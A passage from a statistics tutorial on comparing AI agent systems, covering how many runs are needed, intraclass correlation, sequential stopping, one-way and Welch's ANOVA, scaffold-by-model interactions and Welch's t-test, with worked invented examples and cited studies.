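The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the standard deviations and can use the normal distribution. In practice, the evaluator estimates them from the same runs and uses a t-test, which has a higher critical value to allow for the extra uncertainty. The difference hardly matters for large samples. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) gives both calculations for a paired test, and the exact one adds two observations each time (14 instead of 12, 47 instead of 45, and 126 instead of 124). For two independent groups, the t-test usually adds about one run per system, so the 9 runs in the example become 10. At the stricter threshold, the 12 runs per system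 become 14.

The smallest entries in the table are misleading. Eleven of the 36 are 1, but a t-test is impossible with one run per system because a single score has no variance. One run each is enough only if the evaluator already has a reliable standard deviation for both systems from earlier runs. The entries of 2 allow only a very weak t-test. With two runs per system, the threshold is 4.30 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the power to detect a 5-point difference with a standard deviation of 1.5 is about 45%, not 80%. A third run of each system raises the power to about 86%.

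Some comparisons need far more runs than the median case in the table. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of coding agent and model 52 times each on one task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They scored the programs by AUC, the probability that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Among runs that followed the data rules, the typical standard deviation within a combination was 0.0107, while the mean scores of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.0095. When they compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the agent with the lower overall mean scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

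By the same formula, telling two of these agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. These figures may be too low, because Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka used the widest gaps they had observed, which are partly due to luck. They recommend planning instead for the smallest difference that would change a decision. A team that only wants one good program needs far fewer runs than a team that wants to rank agents, since keeping the best rule-abiding program from three runs raised the median score by 0.0081.

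### When more runs stop helping

In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) looked for a default that needs few runs. They ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems, in English and Spanish and with two kinds of prompt, and compared single-run rankings with the ranking from all three runs. In 10 of 12 "slices" (apparently the three single runs in each of the four settings), at least one pair of models switched order. Averaging two runs removed about 83% of these inversions, and the researchers adopted two runs as their default.

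That recommendation is weaker than it looks, because the three-run reference ranking includes the same runs that are compared with it. Any two-run average uses two thirds of the data behind the reference ranking, and a three-run average must match it perfectly. The study shows that single-run rankings are unstable, but not that two or three runs recover the true order. No comparison gained or lost significance between one run and three, largely because most of the gaps between models were very large.

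In the same study, increasing the number of runs from one to three reduced the standard error by only about 5%. The reduction would have been 42% if run-to-run variation had been the only source of uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty probably came from the choice of problems, which more runs cannot reduce.

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) measures this division. The results of single attempts vary because some tasks are harder than others (the between-task variance, σ_b²) and because the system is inconsistent on the same task (the within-task variance, σ_w²). The ICC is the share that comes from the tasks:

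ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

With N tasks and R runs, the variance of the mean score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is (σ_b² + σ_w² / R) / N. More runs reduce only the within-task term, σ_w² / R. Even with unlimited runs, the confidence interval would be √ICC times as wide as with a single run.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit for 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. At the median ICC of 0.744, two runs would narrow the typical interval by 7%, five by 11%, and unlimited runs by 14%. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs, which left little inconsistency to average out. These were single-answer coding tests at a low temperature, and agents can be much less consistent. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) ran GPT-4o with web search 64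 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark that requires research and tool use. On the hardest level the ICC was 0.304, at which five runs narrow the interval by 33% and unlimited runs by 45%.

The invented systems differ in the same way. If outcomes on different tasks are independent, A's ICC is about 0.95 and C's about 0.37. Repeating runs therefore barely improves an estimate of generalized accuracy for A but improves it considerably for C. This limit doesn't apply to claims about benchmark accuracy, where the tasks are fixed.

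The two studies differ on how many runs it takes to estimate the ICC. Mustahsan and colleagues found that their estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on GAIA's two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest, where GPT-4o's ICC fell from 0.428 with two runs to 0.304 with 64. Much of that fall probably comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the task averages as the between-task variance. Those averages still contain run-to-run noise, especially with few runs. This noise alone would raise a true ICC of 0.30 to about 0.48 with two runs and 0.36 with eight. Zhou and colleagues subtract the noise. In their data, ICC estimates from two or three runs on half the problems differed from the ICC on the other half by about 0.1 on average. That is accurate enough to decide whether to use the remaining budget for more runs or more tasks.

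### Why few runs exaggerate significant differences

A study with low power usually misses a real difference, and it tends to overstate the difference when it does find one. Suppose C's expected score is exactly two tasks higher than B's. With ten runs each, the standard error of the difference is 1.37 tasks, so the observed gap must exceed 1.96 × 1.37 = 2.7 tasks to be significant, and the t-test's threshold is higher still. An observed gap of two tasks would therefore be accurate but not significant. The gaps that do exceed 2.7 tasks average about 3.6, nearly double the true difference.

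With 37 runs each, the threshold falls to 1.4 tasks, and the average significant result is about 2.2 tasks. In both cases, the estimates are unbiased across all experiments. The exaggeration comes from selecting the significant ones, as happens when developers announce improvements that passed a test and drop the rest. A team that plans its next experiment around an inflated gain will also make too few runs, because the required number falls with the square of the difference.

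### Adding runs until the result is significant

If a result falls just short of significance, adding a few runs and retesting until p falls below 0.05 makes the test invalid. Each new test is another chance to get a significant result by luck, and the evaluator stops as soon as one appears.

Albers (2019), in *The problem with unadjusted multiple and sequential statistical testing*, simulated this with two groups that did not differ, starting with two measurements per group and adding one to each until the t-test was significant. With a limit of 25 measurements per group, more than 25% of the experiments produced a false positive, five times the intended rate. Without a limit, every experiment would eventually produce one. In one survey that Albers cites, 55.9% of American psychologists admitted to the practice. Stopping this way also exaggerates the difference, because the evaluator stops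 when the gap happens to be wide.

An evaluator can validly stop early by planning for it and adjusting the threshold. In a *group sequential* test, the evaluator decides in advance when to test. Albers gives the example of testing halfway through and again at the end, with a threshold of 0.029 each time, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. An evaluator could test B against C after 20 runs of each, stop if p is below 0.029, and otherwise test again after 40 runs of each. The estimated difference still needs a correction after an early stop. *Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta on testing product changes, recommends an estimator that accounts for the stopping rule or one that shrinks the result towards zero.

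Other methods allow a test after every run. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) compares an *e-value* to the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. An evaluator can therefore stop and reject the null hypothesis whenever the e-value reaches 20, however often they have looked. This flexibility reduces power. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated a medical trial with 20 scheduled looks and found that e-values had 72.3% power and a group sequential test had 86.1%.

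Bayesian methods can have the same problem. In the same simulation, stopping as soon as the probability that the treatment was better exceeded 97.5% gave a false-positive rate of about 13.5%. Reducing this rate to 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%.

An evaluator can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, regardless of which system is ahead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the interval around a score is narrow enough. In nine test settings, it would have cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97%, and the resulting scores differed from the full-run scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tool scores one system at a time, so an evaluator comparing two systems would have to apply the same kind of rule to the interval around the difference between their scores.

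## Testing all systems together with one-way ANOVA

After the planned runs, the evaluator has ten scores for each system, with means of 50 for A, 52 for B and 54 for C. Because scores vary from run to run, these means would differ a little even if the systems were equally good. One-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether they differ by more than this variation would produce. It is an *omnibus test*, a single test of whether all systems have the same mean. "One-way" means that only one factor, the system, divides the scores into groups.

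The null hypothesis is μ_A = μ_B = μ_C, where μ is a system's expected score on these 100 tasks. The alternative is that the three are not all equal.

### Splitting the variation

ANOVA splits each run's distance from the grand mean, the average of all thirty scores, into the gap between the grand mean and the system's mean and the gap between the system's mean and the run's score. The grand mean here is 52, and C's best run scored 61, which is 9 tasks higher. C's mean is 2 tasks above the grand mean, and the run is another 7 above C's mean.

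The squares of these gaps do not add up for a single run (81 is not 4 + 49). They do add up over all the runs of a system, because the gaps between its runs and its own mean sum to zero and the leftover terms cancel. This gives:

total sum of squares = between-system sum of squares + within-system sum of squares

The between-system sum of squares is 10 × [(50 − 52)² + (52 − 52)² + (54 − 52)²] = 80, because the squared gap between each system's mean and the overall mean counts once for each of its 10 runs. The within-system sum of squares adds the squared gaps between each run and its own system's mean. For A, B and C, this gives 12 + 28 + 140 = 180. The total sum of squares is 260.

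ANOVA then divides each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of gaps that can vary freely, to get a mean square. Once the grand mean is known, two system means determine the third, so the between-system sum has 2 degrees of freedom. Each system's ten runs have 9 degrees of freedom around their own mean, so the within-system sum has 27 across the three systems. F is the between-system mean square divided by the within-system mean square.

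| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between systems | 80 | 2 | 40 | 6.0 | 0.007 |
| Within systems | 180 | 27 | 6.67 | | |
| Total | 260 | 29 | | | |

If the null hypothesis is true, every system has the same expected score. If the systems also have the same run-to-run variance, σ², both mean squares estimate σ². The within-system mean square is the average of the three sample variances. The between-system mean square is ten times the variance of the three means, because a mean of ten runs has variance σ²/10. The means 50, 52 and 54 have a variance of 4, which gives the 40 in the table. Real differences between systems raise the between-system mean square but not the within-system one. Chance would therefore give an F near 1, and a large F is evidence against the null hypothesis. With 2 and 27 degrees of freedom, chance alone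 gives an F above 3.35 in 5% of experiments and above 6.0 in 0.7%.

The evaluator can conclude that A, B and C do not all have the same expected score on these 100 tasks. The test does not identify which systems differ. F would be the same if two systems tied and the third were 3.5 tasks ahead or 3.5 tasks behind. F also does not measure the size of the differences, because it grows with the number of runs. Forty runs of each system with the same means and variances would raise F from 6.0 to 24. Partial eta squared, an effect size, is based on the share of the total sum of squares that lies between systems, and pairwise comparisons show which systems differ. Later sections cover both, including whether an evaluator needs the omnibus test before comparing pairs.

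### Where agent runs break the assumptions

The p-value of 0.007 is correct if the runs are independent, each system's run scores are roughly normally distributed, and all systems have the same run-to-run variance.

Dependence between runs distorts the test most, and adding runs makes the distortion worse. Suppose each system were run on a different afternoon, and the conditions that afternoon gave its ten runs a correlation of only 0.1. The between-system mean square would then average 1.9 times its correct value and the within-system mean square 0.9 times, so F would be about 2.1 times too large. Dividing the F of 6.0 by 2.1 gives 2.8, which raises p from 0.007 to 0.08.

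Server conditions may well create such a correlation. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) had a fixed version of GPT-4o answer the same physics question ten times every three hours for almost three months, 6,930 times in all. The average score rose and fell in daily and weekly patterns, which together spanned 0.139 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to these patterns. That share looks too high, because a wave of amplitude a has a variance of a²/2, and the variances calculated from the six reported amplitudes add up to only about 10% of the total. The study also covers only one question. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports fairly stable average results for an agent based on GPT-4.1 that was run on five days, including a weekend, although responses came faster at the weekend.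 Time effects may be small for many systems, but an evaluator rarely knows this in advance, and interleaving the runs takes little extra effort.

Plotting each system's scores against the time of the run can reveal a drift or a sudden shift. Identical scores in successive runs may point to a cache. Both checks can easily miss problems with only ten runs, so the evaluator has to rely mainly on the design, using clean environments, separate seeds and interleaved blocks. If the runs are in blocks, or if the analysis uses the score on each task, the evaluator needs repeated-measures ANOVA, which a later section explains.

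Normality is usually a smaller problem. Each attempt at a task can only pass or fail, so individual results are not normally distributed, but a run score is the sum of 100 such results. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent results approaches a normal distribution when no single result dominates it.

Only tasks that a system solves in some runs and fails in others add to the variance of its scores. If tasks are independent, each of these adds at most 0.25, so C's variance of 15.56 requires at least 63 of them, while six could produce A's variance of 1.33. A's scores therefore take only a few whole-number values between 48 and 52. Their distribution is only roughly bell-shaped, but it is symmetrical, and averaging ten runs smooths it further. Skewed scores are more likely when a system solves nearly every task, because a run can then score far below the mean but not far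 above it.

Bjarnason and colleagues checked their SWE-Bench-Verified scores with the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a sample matches a normal distribution. Eleven of their twelve groups of ten runs passed at the 5% level. One failure in twelve would not be unusual even if all the data were normal. However, the test often misses moderate departures from normality in samples of ten, so the result supports normality but does not prove it.

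A failure that affects a whole run can distort the ANOVA more than mild skew. If an outage had cut C's lowest score from 47 to 17, C's mean would have fallen to 51 and the within-system sum of squares would have risen from 180 to 1,410. F would have dropped from 6.0 to 0.19 and p would have risen to 0.83. Such a run is easy to see in a plot of the thirty scores. For a more sensitive check, the evaluator can calculate the variance of each task's results over the ten runs and add these variances. If the variance of the run scores is far above that sum, something is raising or lowering the results of many tasks together.

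Equal variances are the hardest assumption to defend. A new model, prompt or retry rule can change the number of unstable tasks, which changes the run-to-run variance. In the invented data, C's variance is almost twelve times A's. The twelve groups that Bjarnason and colleagues measured have standard deviations from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so the largest variance is 6.6 times the smallest. Twelve estimates from ten runs each could easily differ that much by chance, and ten runs are usually too few to show whether the variances are equal.

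How much unequal variances distort the test depends on how the evaluator distributes the runs. Suppose A, B and C had the variances in the data but the same expected score. With ten runs each, the nominal 5% test would give a false positive between 7% and 8% of the time. With 20 runs of A, 10 of B and 5 of C, the rate would exceed 20%, because A, the stable system, would supply most of the runs and pull the pooled variance down. With 5 runs of A, 10 of B and 20 of C, the rate would fall to about 1%, and the test would miss many real differences. The classical test is therefore too strict when the most variable system gets extra runs, which is the efficient way to plan a comparison.

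### Why a preliminary variance test does not help

Some textbooks and software packages suggest first testing whether the groups have equal variances, then using the classical F test if the variances appear equal and a different method if they do not. The usual preliminary test is Levene's, which applies ANOVA to each score's distance from the centre of its group.

For the invented data, Levene's test gives p = 0.037, so it only just detects a twelvefold difference in variance. With five runs of each system, it would often miss a difference that large, and an evaluator relying on the non-significant result would then use the classical test even though the variances were very different. With hundreds of runs, the test detects differences too small to matter.

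Using the same scores to choose the test and then to run it also fails to hold the overall false-positive rate at the intended level. *A note on preliminary tests of equality of variances* (Zimmerman, 2004) states that preliminary tests of equal variances "are no longer widely recommended by statisticians", and its simulations give further reasons to abandon them. The preliminary test is also unnecessary, since a test that allows for unequal variances works well when the variances are equal.

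### Welch's ANOVA

Welch's ANOVA tests the same null hypothesis without pooling the variances. It weights each system by its number of runs divided by its variance, w = n / s². This weight is one divided by the squared standard error, so a more precisely measured mean counts for more. The weights are 10 / 1.33 = 7.5 for A, 10 / 3.11 = 3.21 for B and 10 / 15.56 = 0.64 for C, and their sum, W, is 11.36.

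The weighted grand mean is (7.5 × 50 + 3.21 × 52 + 0.64 × 54) / 11.36 = 50.79. It is close to A's mean because A has two thirds of the weight.

| System | Weight | Mean | Gap from 50.79 | Weight × gap² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.50 | 50 | −0.79 | 4.71 |
| B | 3.21 | 52 | 1.21 | 4.69 |
| C | 0.64 | 54 | 3.21 | 6.61 |
| Sum | 11.36 | | | 16.01 |

Dividing 16.01 by k − 1, where k is the number of systems, gives 8.01. This would be the F statistic if the variances were known exactly. Since the evaluator has only estimated them, Welch's method makes a correction based on the quantity h:

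h = Σ (1 − w / W)² / (n − 1)

For these data h is 0.169. The rest of the calculation is:

F = 8.01 / [1 + 2(k − 2)h / (k² − 1)] = 8.01 / 1.042 = 7.68

second degrees of freedom = (k² − 1) / 3h = 8 / 0.506 = 15.8

An F of 7.68 with 2 and 15.8 degrees of freedom gives p = 0.005. The denominator degrees of freedom fell from 27 to 15.8 because C's variance is poorly known, which makes the whole comparison less certain.

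The p-value from Welch's test is nevertheless slightly smaller than the one from the classical test. The classical test assumes that every system has the pooled standard deviation of 2.58 tasks, more than twice A's own 1.15, and so understates the reliability of the gap between A and B. Welch's test uses each system's own variance, which is small for A and B.

The classical test can also exaggerate the evidence. If B's mean had been 50, like A's, and all three variances had stayed the same, the evidence for a difference would have come entirely from C, the noisiest system. The classical test would have given F = 8.0 and p = 0.002, while Welch's would have given F = 4.65 and p = 0.026. The classical result is too strong because pooling the variances makes C's mean look more precise than it is.

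The main evidence for using Welch's test by default comes from simulations in *Taking Parametric Assumptions Seriously* (Delacre et al., 2019), which compared it with the classical F test and the Brown–Forsythe test, another alternative for unequal variances. The simulations covered 3,840 scenarios with two to five groups, a million data sets in each, and varied the group sizes, standard deviations and distribution shapes. The classical test's false-positive rate stayed close to 5% when the standard deviations were equal, but was too high or too low when they were unequal, depending on which group was larger. In those cases, the rate for Welch's test generally stayed closer to 5%.

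With normal data and equal variances, Welch's test had only slightly less power than the classical test. For example, with three systems, ten runs each and equal sample variances, Welch's test has 18 degrees of freedom instead of 27, and the gaps between the means must be about 5% wider to reach significance. This loss of power is small compared with the protection Welch's test gives against a false-positive rate that can exceed 20%.

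The simulations support Welch's test less firmly for experiments as small as most agent comparisons. All simulated groups but one had at least 20 observations, and the remaining group had at least 10. Delacre and colleagues also warn that the test may not control false positives when small samples are skewed. They define small as fewer than 50 observations per group when comparing up to four groups, and they recommend equal group sizes where possible. Welch's test is a sound default for ten roughly symmetrical run scores per system. If a system fails only one or two tasks per run, its scores may be skewed, so their distribution should be checked too.

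### Crossing scaffolds with models

One-way ANOVA treats each system as a separate, unrelated group, but developers often want to know which part of a system made the difference, such as the scaffold (the control code around the model). To find out, they can use a *factorial* design, which runs every scaffold with every model. Factorial ANOVA then splits the between-system sum of squares into a part for the model, a part for the scaffold and a part for their *interaction*. The model and scaffold parts are *main effects*. The main effect of scaffold, for example, compares each scaffold's mean over all the models. An interaction means that the difference between scaffolds depends on the model.

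The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues has this structure. These are its mean scores at temperature 0:

| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym | Change with R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 22.3% | +5.9 points |
| DeepSWE-preview | 20.4% | 19.2% | −1.2 points |
| Devstral-2 | 63.8% | 35.4% | −28.4 points |
| Average | 33.5% | 25.6% | −7.9 points |

The published means and standard deviations are enough to calculate the ANOVA. The scaffold has a sum of squares of about 936 and an F of about 420 on 1 and 54 degrees of freedom, so its main effect is highly significant. On average, nano-agent scores about eight points higher than R2E-Gym, but only because of Devstral-2. Without that model, R2E-Gym would lead by about two points, and with Qwen3-32B it leads by almost six. The interaction between scaffold and model has a sum of squares of about 3,280, three and a half times that of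 the scaffold.

These data therefore can't support the claim that nano-agent is the better scaffold, despite the tiny p-value. The evaluator should report and test the scaffold difference separately for each model. If one scaffold had scored higher with every model, by three points with one and eight with another, the interaction might still have been significant, but the evaluator could have correctly called that scaffold better with all three models tested.

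Interactions that change only the size of a difference, not its direction, also depend on the scale. A scaffold that halves the failure rate adds 30 points to a model that solves 40% of the tasks but only 5 points to one that solves 90%. This is an interaction when the effect is measured in percentage points, but not when it is measured as a proportional change in the failure rate. A reversal such as the one between Qwen3-32B and Devstral-2 remains on any scale that preserves the order of the scores.

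*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds with five models on the same research and tool-use questions, with three attempts at each. Starace used a logistic mixed model, which suits pass/fail results, and found a clear interaction between scaffold and model (p < 0.0001). On the harder questions, a scaffold with separate planning, acting and rating roles raised Claude Opus 4.7 from 56% to 84% compared with a simple loop of reasoning and tool use. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault. The gains for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were about 6 and 2 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus gained the most on the harder questions. The simple loop also had different web tools and no text editor, so part of its deficit may come from the tools rather than the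 loop itself.

Public leaderboards provide less certain evidence because each team chooses its own combinations of scaffold and model. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched SWE-bench Verified submissions for pairs of scaffolds that teams had used with the same two models. Six of nine interactions between scaffold and model were significant after correction for multiple tests. The scaffold from the company EPAM beat one called Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but lost to it with GPT-4o, a swing of 75.5 of the 500 tasks. However, three submissions that combined EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at different dates solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so changes to the scaffold could account for much of the apparent interaction. A planned experiment with a fixed version of each scaffold would avoid this problem.

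*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) estimated the size of such interactions from 35 submissions to the same leaderboard, in which ten models and ten scaffolds overlapped. Models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 14% (95% interval 2% to 39%) and particular pairings for 5%. The pairing share was statistically significant, but it includes run-to-run noise and version changes because most teams submitted each combination only once. When two models appeared in the same two scaffolds, they swapped order in only 2 of 15 comparisons. On this evidence, one model's advantage over another is more likely to hold in a different scaffold than one scaffold's advantage is to hold with a different model.

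The same issue arises when developers test the components of a scaffold one at a time and add up the gains. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) studied systems that search a document collection before answering. Adding the separate gains from three retrieval techniques predicted a 47% improvement in search quality, but combining the techniques improved it by only 17%, apparently because they partly duplicated one another. Gains in how faithfully the answers followed the documents did add up, with a predicted improvement of 28% and an actual improvement of 32% in the best full system. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports mostly additive effects for all 32 combinations of five scaffold components on a set of multi-step questions. A model with only main effects explained 87% of the variance in combinations left out of the fit, compared with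 75% for a model that also included every pairwise interaction. That favours the simpler model for prediction, but 32 averages are too few to estimate ten interactions well.

A main effect can also be small because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, while its interaction with the benchmark explained 1.5%. A scaffold that appears harmless on average may therefore lower safety on a particular benchmark.

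A non-significant interaction is weak evidence that a scaffold works equally well with every model, because interactions are hard to detect. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) tested two Claude models with each of three kinds of feedback on 55 coding tasks. The model had a large effect (F(1, 54) = 53.46), but the interaction between model and feedback was not significant (p = 0.45). By the paper's calculation, the tests for feedback and for the interaction had only 11% and 17% power, respectively, and 80% power would have required seven to nine times as many tasks.

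With two scaffolds, two models and n runs of each combination, the average scaffold difference has a standard error of σ / √n, where σ is the standard deviation of run scores. The interaction is the difference between two scaffold differences, and its standard error is 2σ / √n. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting a main effect of the same size. If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a two-point main effect with 80% power takes about 5 runs of each combination, while detecting a two-point interaction takes about 18, or 72 runs in all.

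## Comparing two systems with Welch's t-test

ANOVA gives strong evidence that A, B and C do not all have the same expected score, but a team choosing between B and C needs to know whether those two differ. Welch's t-test compares the mean run scores of two systems without assuming that they have the same run-to-run variance. Like one-way ANOVA, it requires independent runs. Runs in blocks need a paired test, which a later section covers.

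### The statistic

The mean of n independent runs has variance σ²/n. When two means are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Welch's statistic estimates that sum from the sample variances, takes the square root to get a standard error, and divides the observed difference by it:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For A and B, the standard error is √(1.33/10 + 3.11/10) = √0.444 = 0.667 tasks. The means differ by 2 tasks, so t = 2 / 0.667 = 3.00.

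If the evaluator knew the true variances, t would follow a normal distribution under the null hypothesis, and chance would produce a gap of three standard errors or more in only 0.27% of experiments. But the evaluator has to estimate the standard error from ten runs of each system. When the estimate is too low, t is too high, so large values of t are more common than under the normal distribution. Student's t distribution accounts for this with heavier tails. Fewer degrees of freedom make the tails heavier, so a given t is weaker evidence.

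### Where the fractional degrees of freedom come from

For a single system with normally distributed scores, the sample variance s² has n − 1 degrees of freedom, written ν. The quantity νs²/σ² then follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of ν squared standard normal values. It has mean ν and variance 2ν, so the variance of s² is 2σ⁴/ν. Turning this around gives a definition of degrees of freedom that does not depend on counting anything:

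ν = 2 × (expected value of the estimate)² / (variance of the estimate)

The more precisely an experiment estimates a variance, the more degrees of freedom the estimate has.

The squared standard error in Welch's test, s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂, is a sum of two chi-square variables that usually have different scales, so it has no simple distribution. *Explicit Gamma-Stein Bounds for Satterthwaite's Approximation* (Bailly, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual solution to a 1938 paper by Welch, who replaced the sum with a single scaled chi-square variable with the same mean and variance. Satterthwaite extended the method to sums of any number of such terms in 1941 and 1946.

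von Davier (2024), in *A Modified Satterthwaite (1941,1946) Effective Degrees of Freedom Approximation*, sets out the calculation. The two sample variances are independent, so the variance of the sum is 2(σ₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + 2(σ₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1). Putting this into the definition above, and using the sample variances in place of the true ones, gives the Welch–Satterthwaite degrees of freedom:

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

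For A and B this is 0.444² / (0.133²/9 + 0.311²/9) = 15.5. The result is rarely a whole number because it comes from matching two variances rather than from counting runs. The formula for the t distribution works for any positive ν, and the distribution with 15.5 degrees of freedom lies between those with 15 and 16.

When both systems make n runs, the formula simplifies to ν = (n − 1) / [w² + (1 − w)²], where w is the noisier system's share of the squared standard error. With ten runs each and equal variances, w is one half and ν is 18, the same as in a pooled t-test. As the noisier system's variance grows relative to the other's, w approaches 1 and ν falls towards 9, the degrees of freedom of the noisier system alone. This is because the standard error then depends almost entirely on that system's variance, and the other system's ten runs add no information about it.

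An extreme case appears in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which compares the effects of intervening on two groups of neurons in medical language models. Each group has 500 observations, so ν could be as high as 998. One group varies far more than the other, and in the comparison with the smallest t, ν is about 499. Student's t-test, which pools the two variances, would have given almost the same result, although the paper states that it would have been badly misleading. Both tests give the same t when group sizes are equal, and the t distributions with 499 and 998 degrees of freedom are nearly identical. The choice of test matters when the groups are small or unequal in size.

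The formula also supports the earlier advice to give the noisier system more runs. Suppose a team has 25 runs to split between A and C, and the means and variances stay the same. With 20 runs of A and 5 of C, the standard error is 1.78 tasks on 4.2 degrees of freedom, and p is about 0.09. With 5 runs of A and 20 of C, the standard error is 1.02 tasks on 22 degrees of freedom, and p is below 0.001.

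The method is an approximation, and von Davier notes that Satterthwaite warned it may be poor when the separate variances have few degrees of freedom. Each variance has nine degrees of freedom with ten runs per system but only two with three runs, so an evaluator with three runs should treat a p-value near the threshold with caution.

### The three pairs

| Pair | Difference | Standard error | Noisier system's share of squared standard error | t | Degrees of freedom | p | 95% interval for the difference |
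|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 2 | 0.67 | B, 70% | 3.00 | 15.5 | 0.009 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| A–C | 4 | 1.30 | C, 92% | 3.08 | 10.5 | 0.011 | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| B–C | 2 | 1.37 | C, 83% | 1.46 | 12.5 | 0.17 | −1.0 to 5.0 |

B beats A by two tasks and C beats B by two tasks, but only the first difference is significant. C beats A by four tasks, yet the evidence for that difference is no stronger than the evidence that B beats A. Both results are due to C's high variance, which makes its mean uncertain by more than a task. These p-values are not yet adjusted for making three comparisons.

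### How pooling brings a third system into the comparison

Classical follow-up tests to ANOVA instead calculate the standard error for every pair from the within-system mean square in the ANOVA table, which pools the variances of all the systems. For these data the mean square is 6.67, so every pair has a standard error of √(6.67 × 2/10) = 1.15 tasks and 27 degrees of freedom.

| Pair | Separate variances: t | p | Pooled over all three systems: t | p |
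|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 3.00 | 0.009 | 1.73 | 0.095 |
| A–C | 3.08 | 0.011 | 3.46 | 0.002 |
| B–C | 1.46 | 0.17 | 1.73 | 0.095 |

For the same twenty scores, the difference between A and B is significant with separate variances but not with the pooled variance. C is not part of this comparison, but its runs contribute 140 of the 180 points in the within-system sum of squares. The pooled test therefore greatly overestimates the variance of A and B. If C's variance had been below about 9.8 instead of 15.56, B would have been significantly better than A in the pooled test.

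For the pairs that include C, pooling has the opposite effect, and the p-value for A–C falls from 0.011 to 0.002.

*k-Sample t-Test Redux* (2013) gives a general form of the statistic. Each system's mean gets a coefficient c, and the squared standard error is the sum of c²s²/n over all systems. To compare B with A, the coefficients are −1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. With separate variances, C's zero coefficient removes C from both the difference in means and the standard error, whereas a pooled error term still includes C's variance.

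Pooling is justified if all systems have the same variance, because every run then helps to estimate it. With three systems and ten runs each, the comparison of A with B would have 27 degrees of freedom instead of about 18. That is a small gain for agent systems, whose variances often differ. Readers can usually tell from the degrees of freedom which method a published result used. In this example, 27 means that the analyst pooled the variances of all three systems, 18 means that they pooled only those of the pair, and a fraction means that they used Welch's test.

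### Welch's test as the default

Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) recommend Welch's test as the default for comparing two groups, for the same reasons that favour Welch's ANOVA. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, make the same recommendation for agents that search computer systems for security weaknesses, because such agents can differ in variance and the test remains appropriate when the numbers of runs differ.

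de Winter (2025) disagrees with the general rule. The simulations in the data supplement to *Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test* confirm that Welch's test keeps the false-positive rate near 5% for normal data with unequal variances and sample sizes. With skewed data, however, the rate was too high. This objection has little force for the roughly symmetrical scores of A, B and C, but it matters more for a system that solves nearly every task.

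### A real case: two studies of diagnostic reports

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) uses Welch's t-test in two experiments with human participants. The program it describes is a multi-agent system that reads the records of many agent attempts and writes a report on recurring failures. The experiments tested whether this report helped engineers improve an agent more than a report from CC Subagents, a simpler setup of the coding agent Claude Code.

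In the first experiment, 12 professional software engineers worked on an agent for SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks. The researchers randomly gave six of them one report and six the other, without telling them which program had written it. Each engineer had 90 minutes to modify the agent's scaffold. The researchers then ran each modified scaffold three times on 100 tasks that the engineers had not seen and averaged the three scores.

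The CC Subagents group averaged 43.2% with a standard deviation of 9.95 points, and the Insights Generator group averaged 57.4% with a standard deviation of 3.69. The difference is 14.17 points before rounding, with a standard error of √(9.95²/6 + 3.69²/6) = 4.33 points. This gives t = 3.27 on 6.35 degrees of freedom and p = 0.016. The maximum for two groups of six is 10 degrees of freedom, but the CC Subagents group contributes 88% of the squared standard error, so the result is close to that group's own 5. The published 95% interval of 3.56 to 24.78 points is as wide as 6 degrees of freedom would make it. Rounding down is a common precaution, and the unrounded value would give an interval of about 3.7 to 24.6 points.

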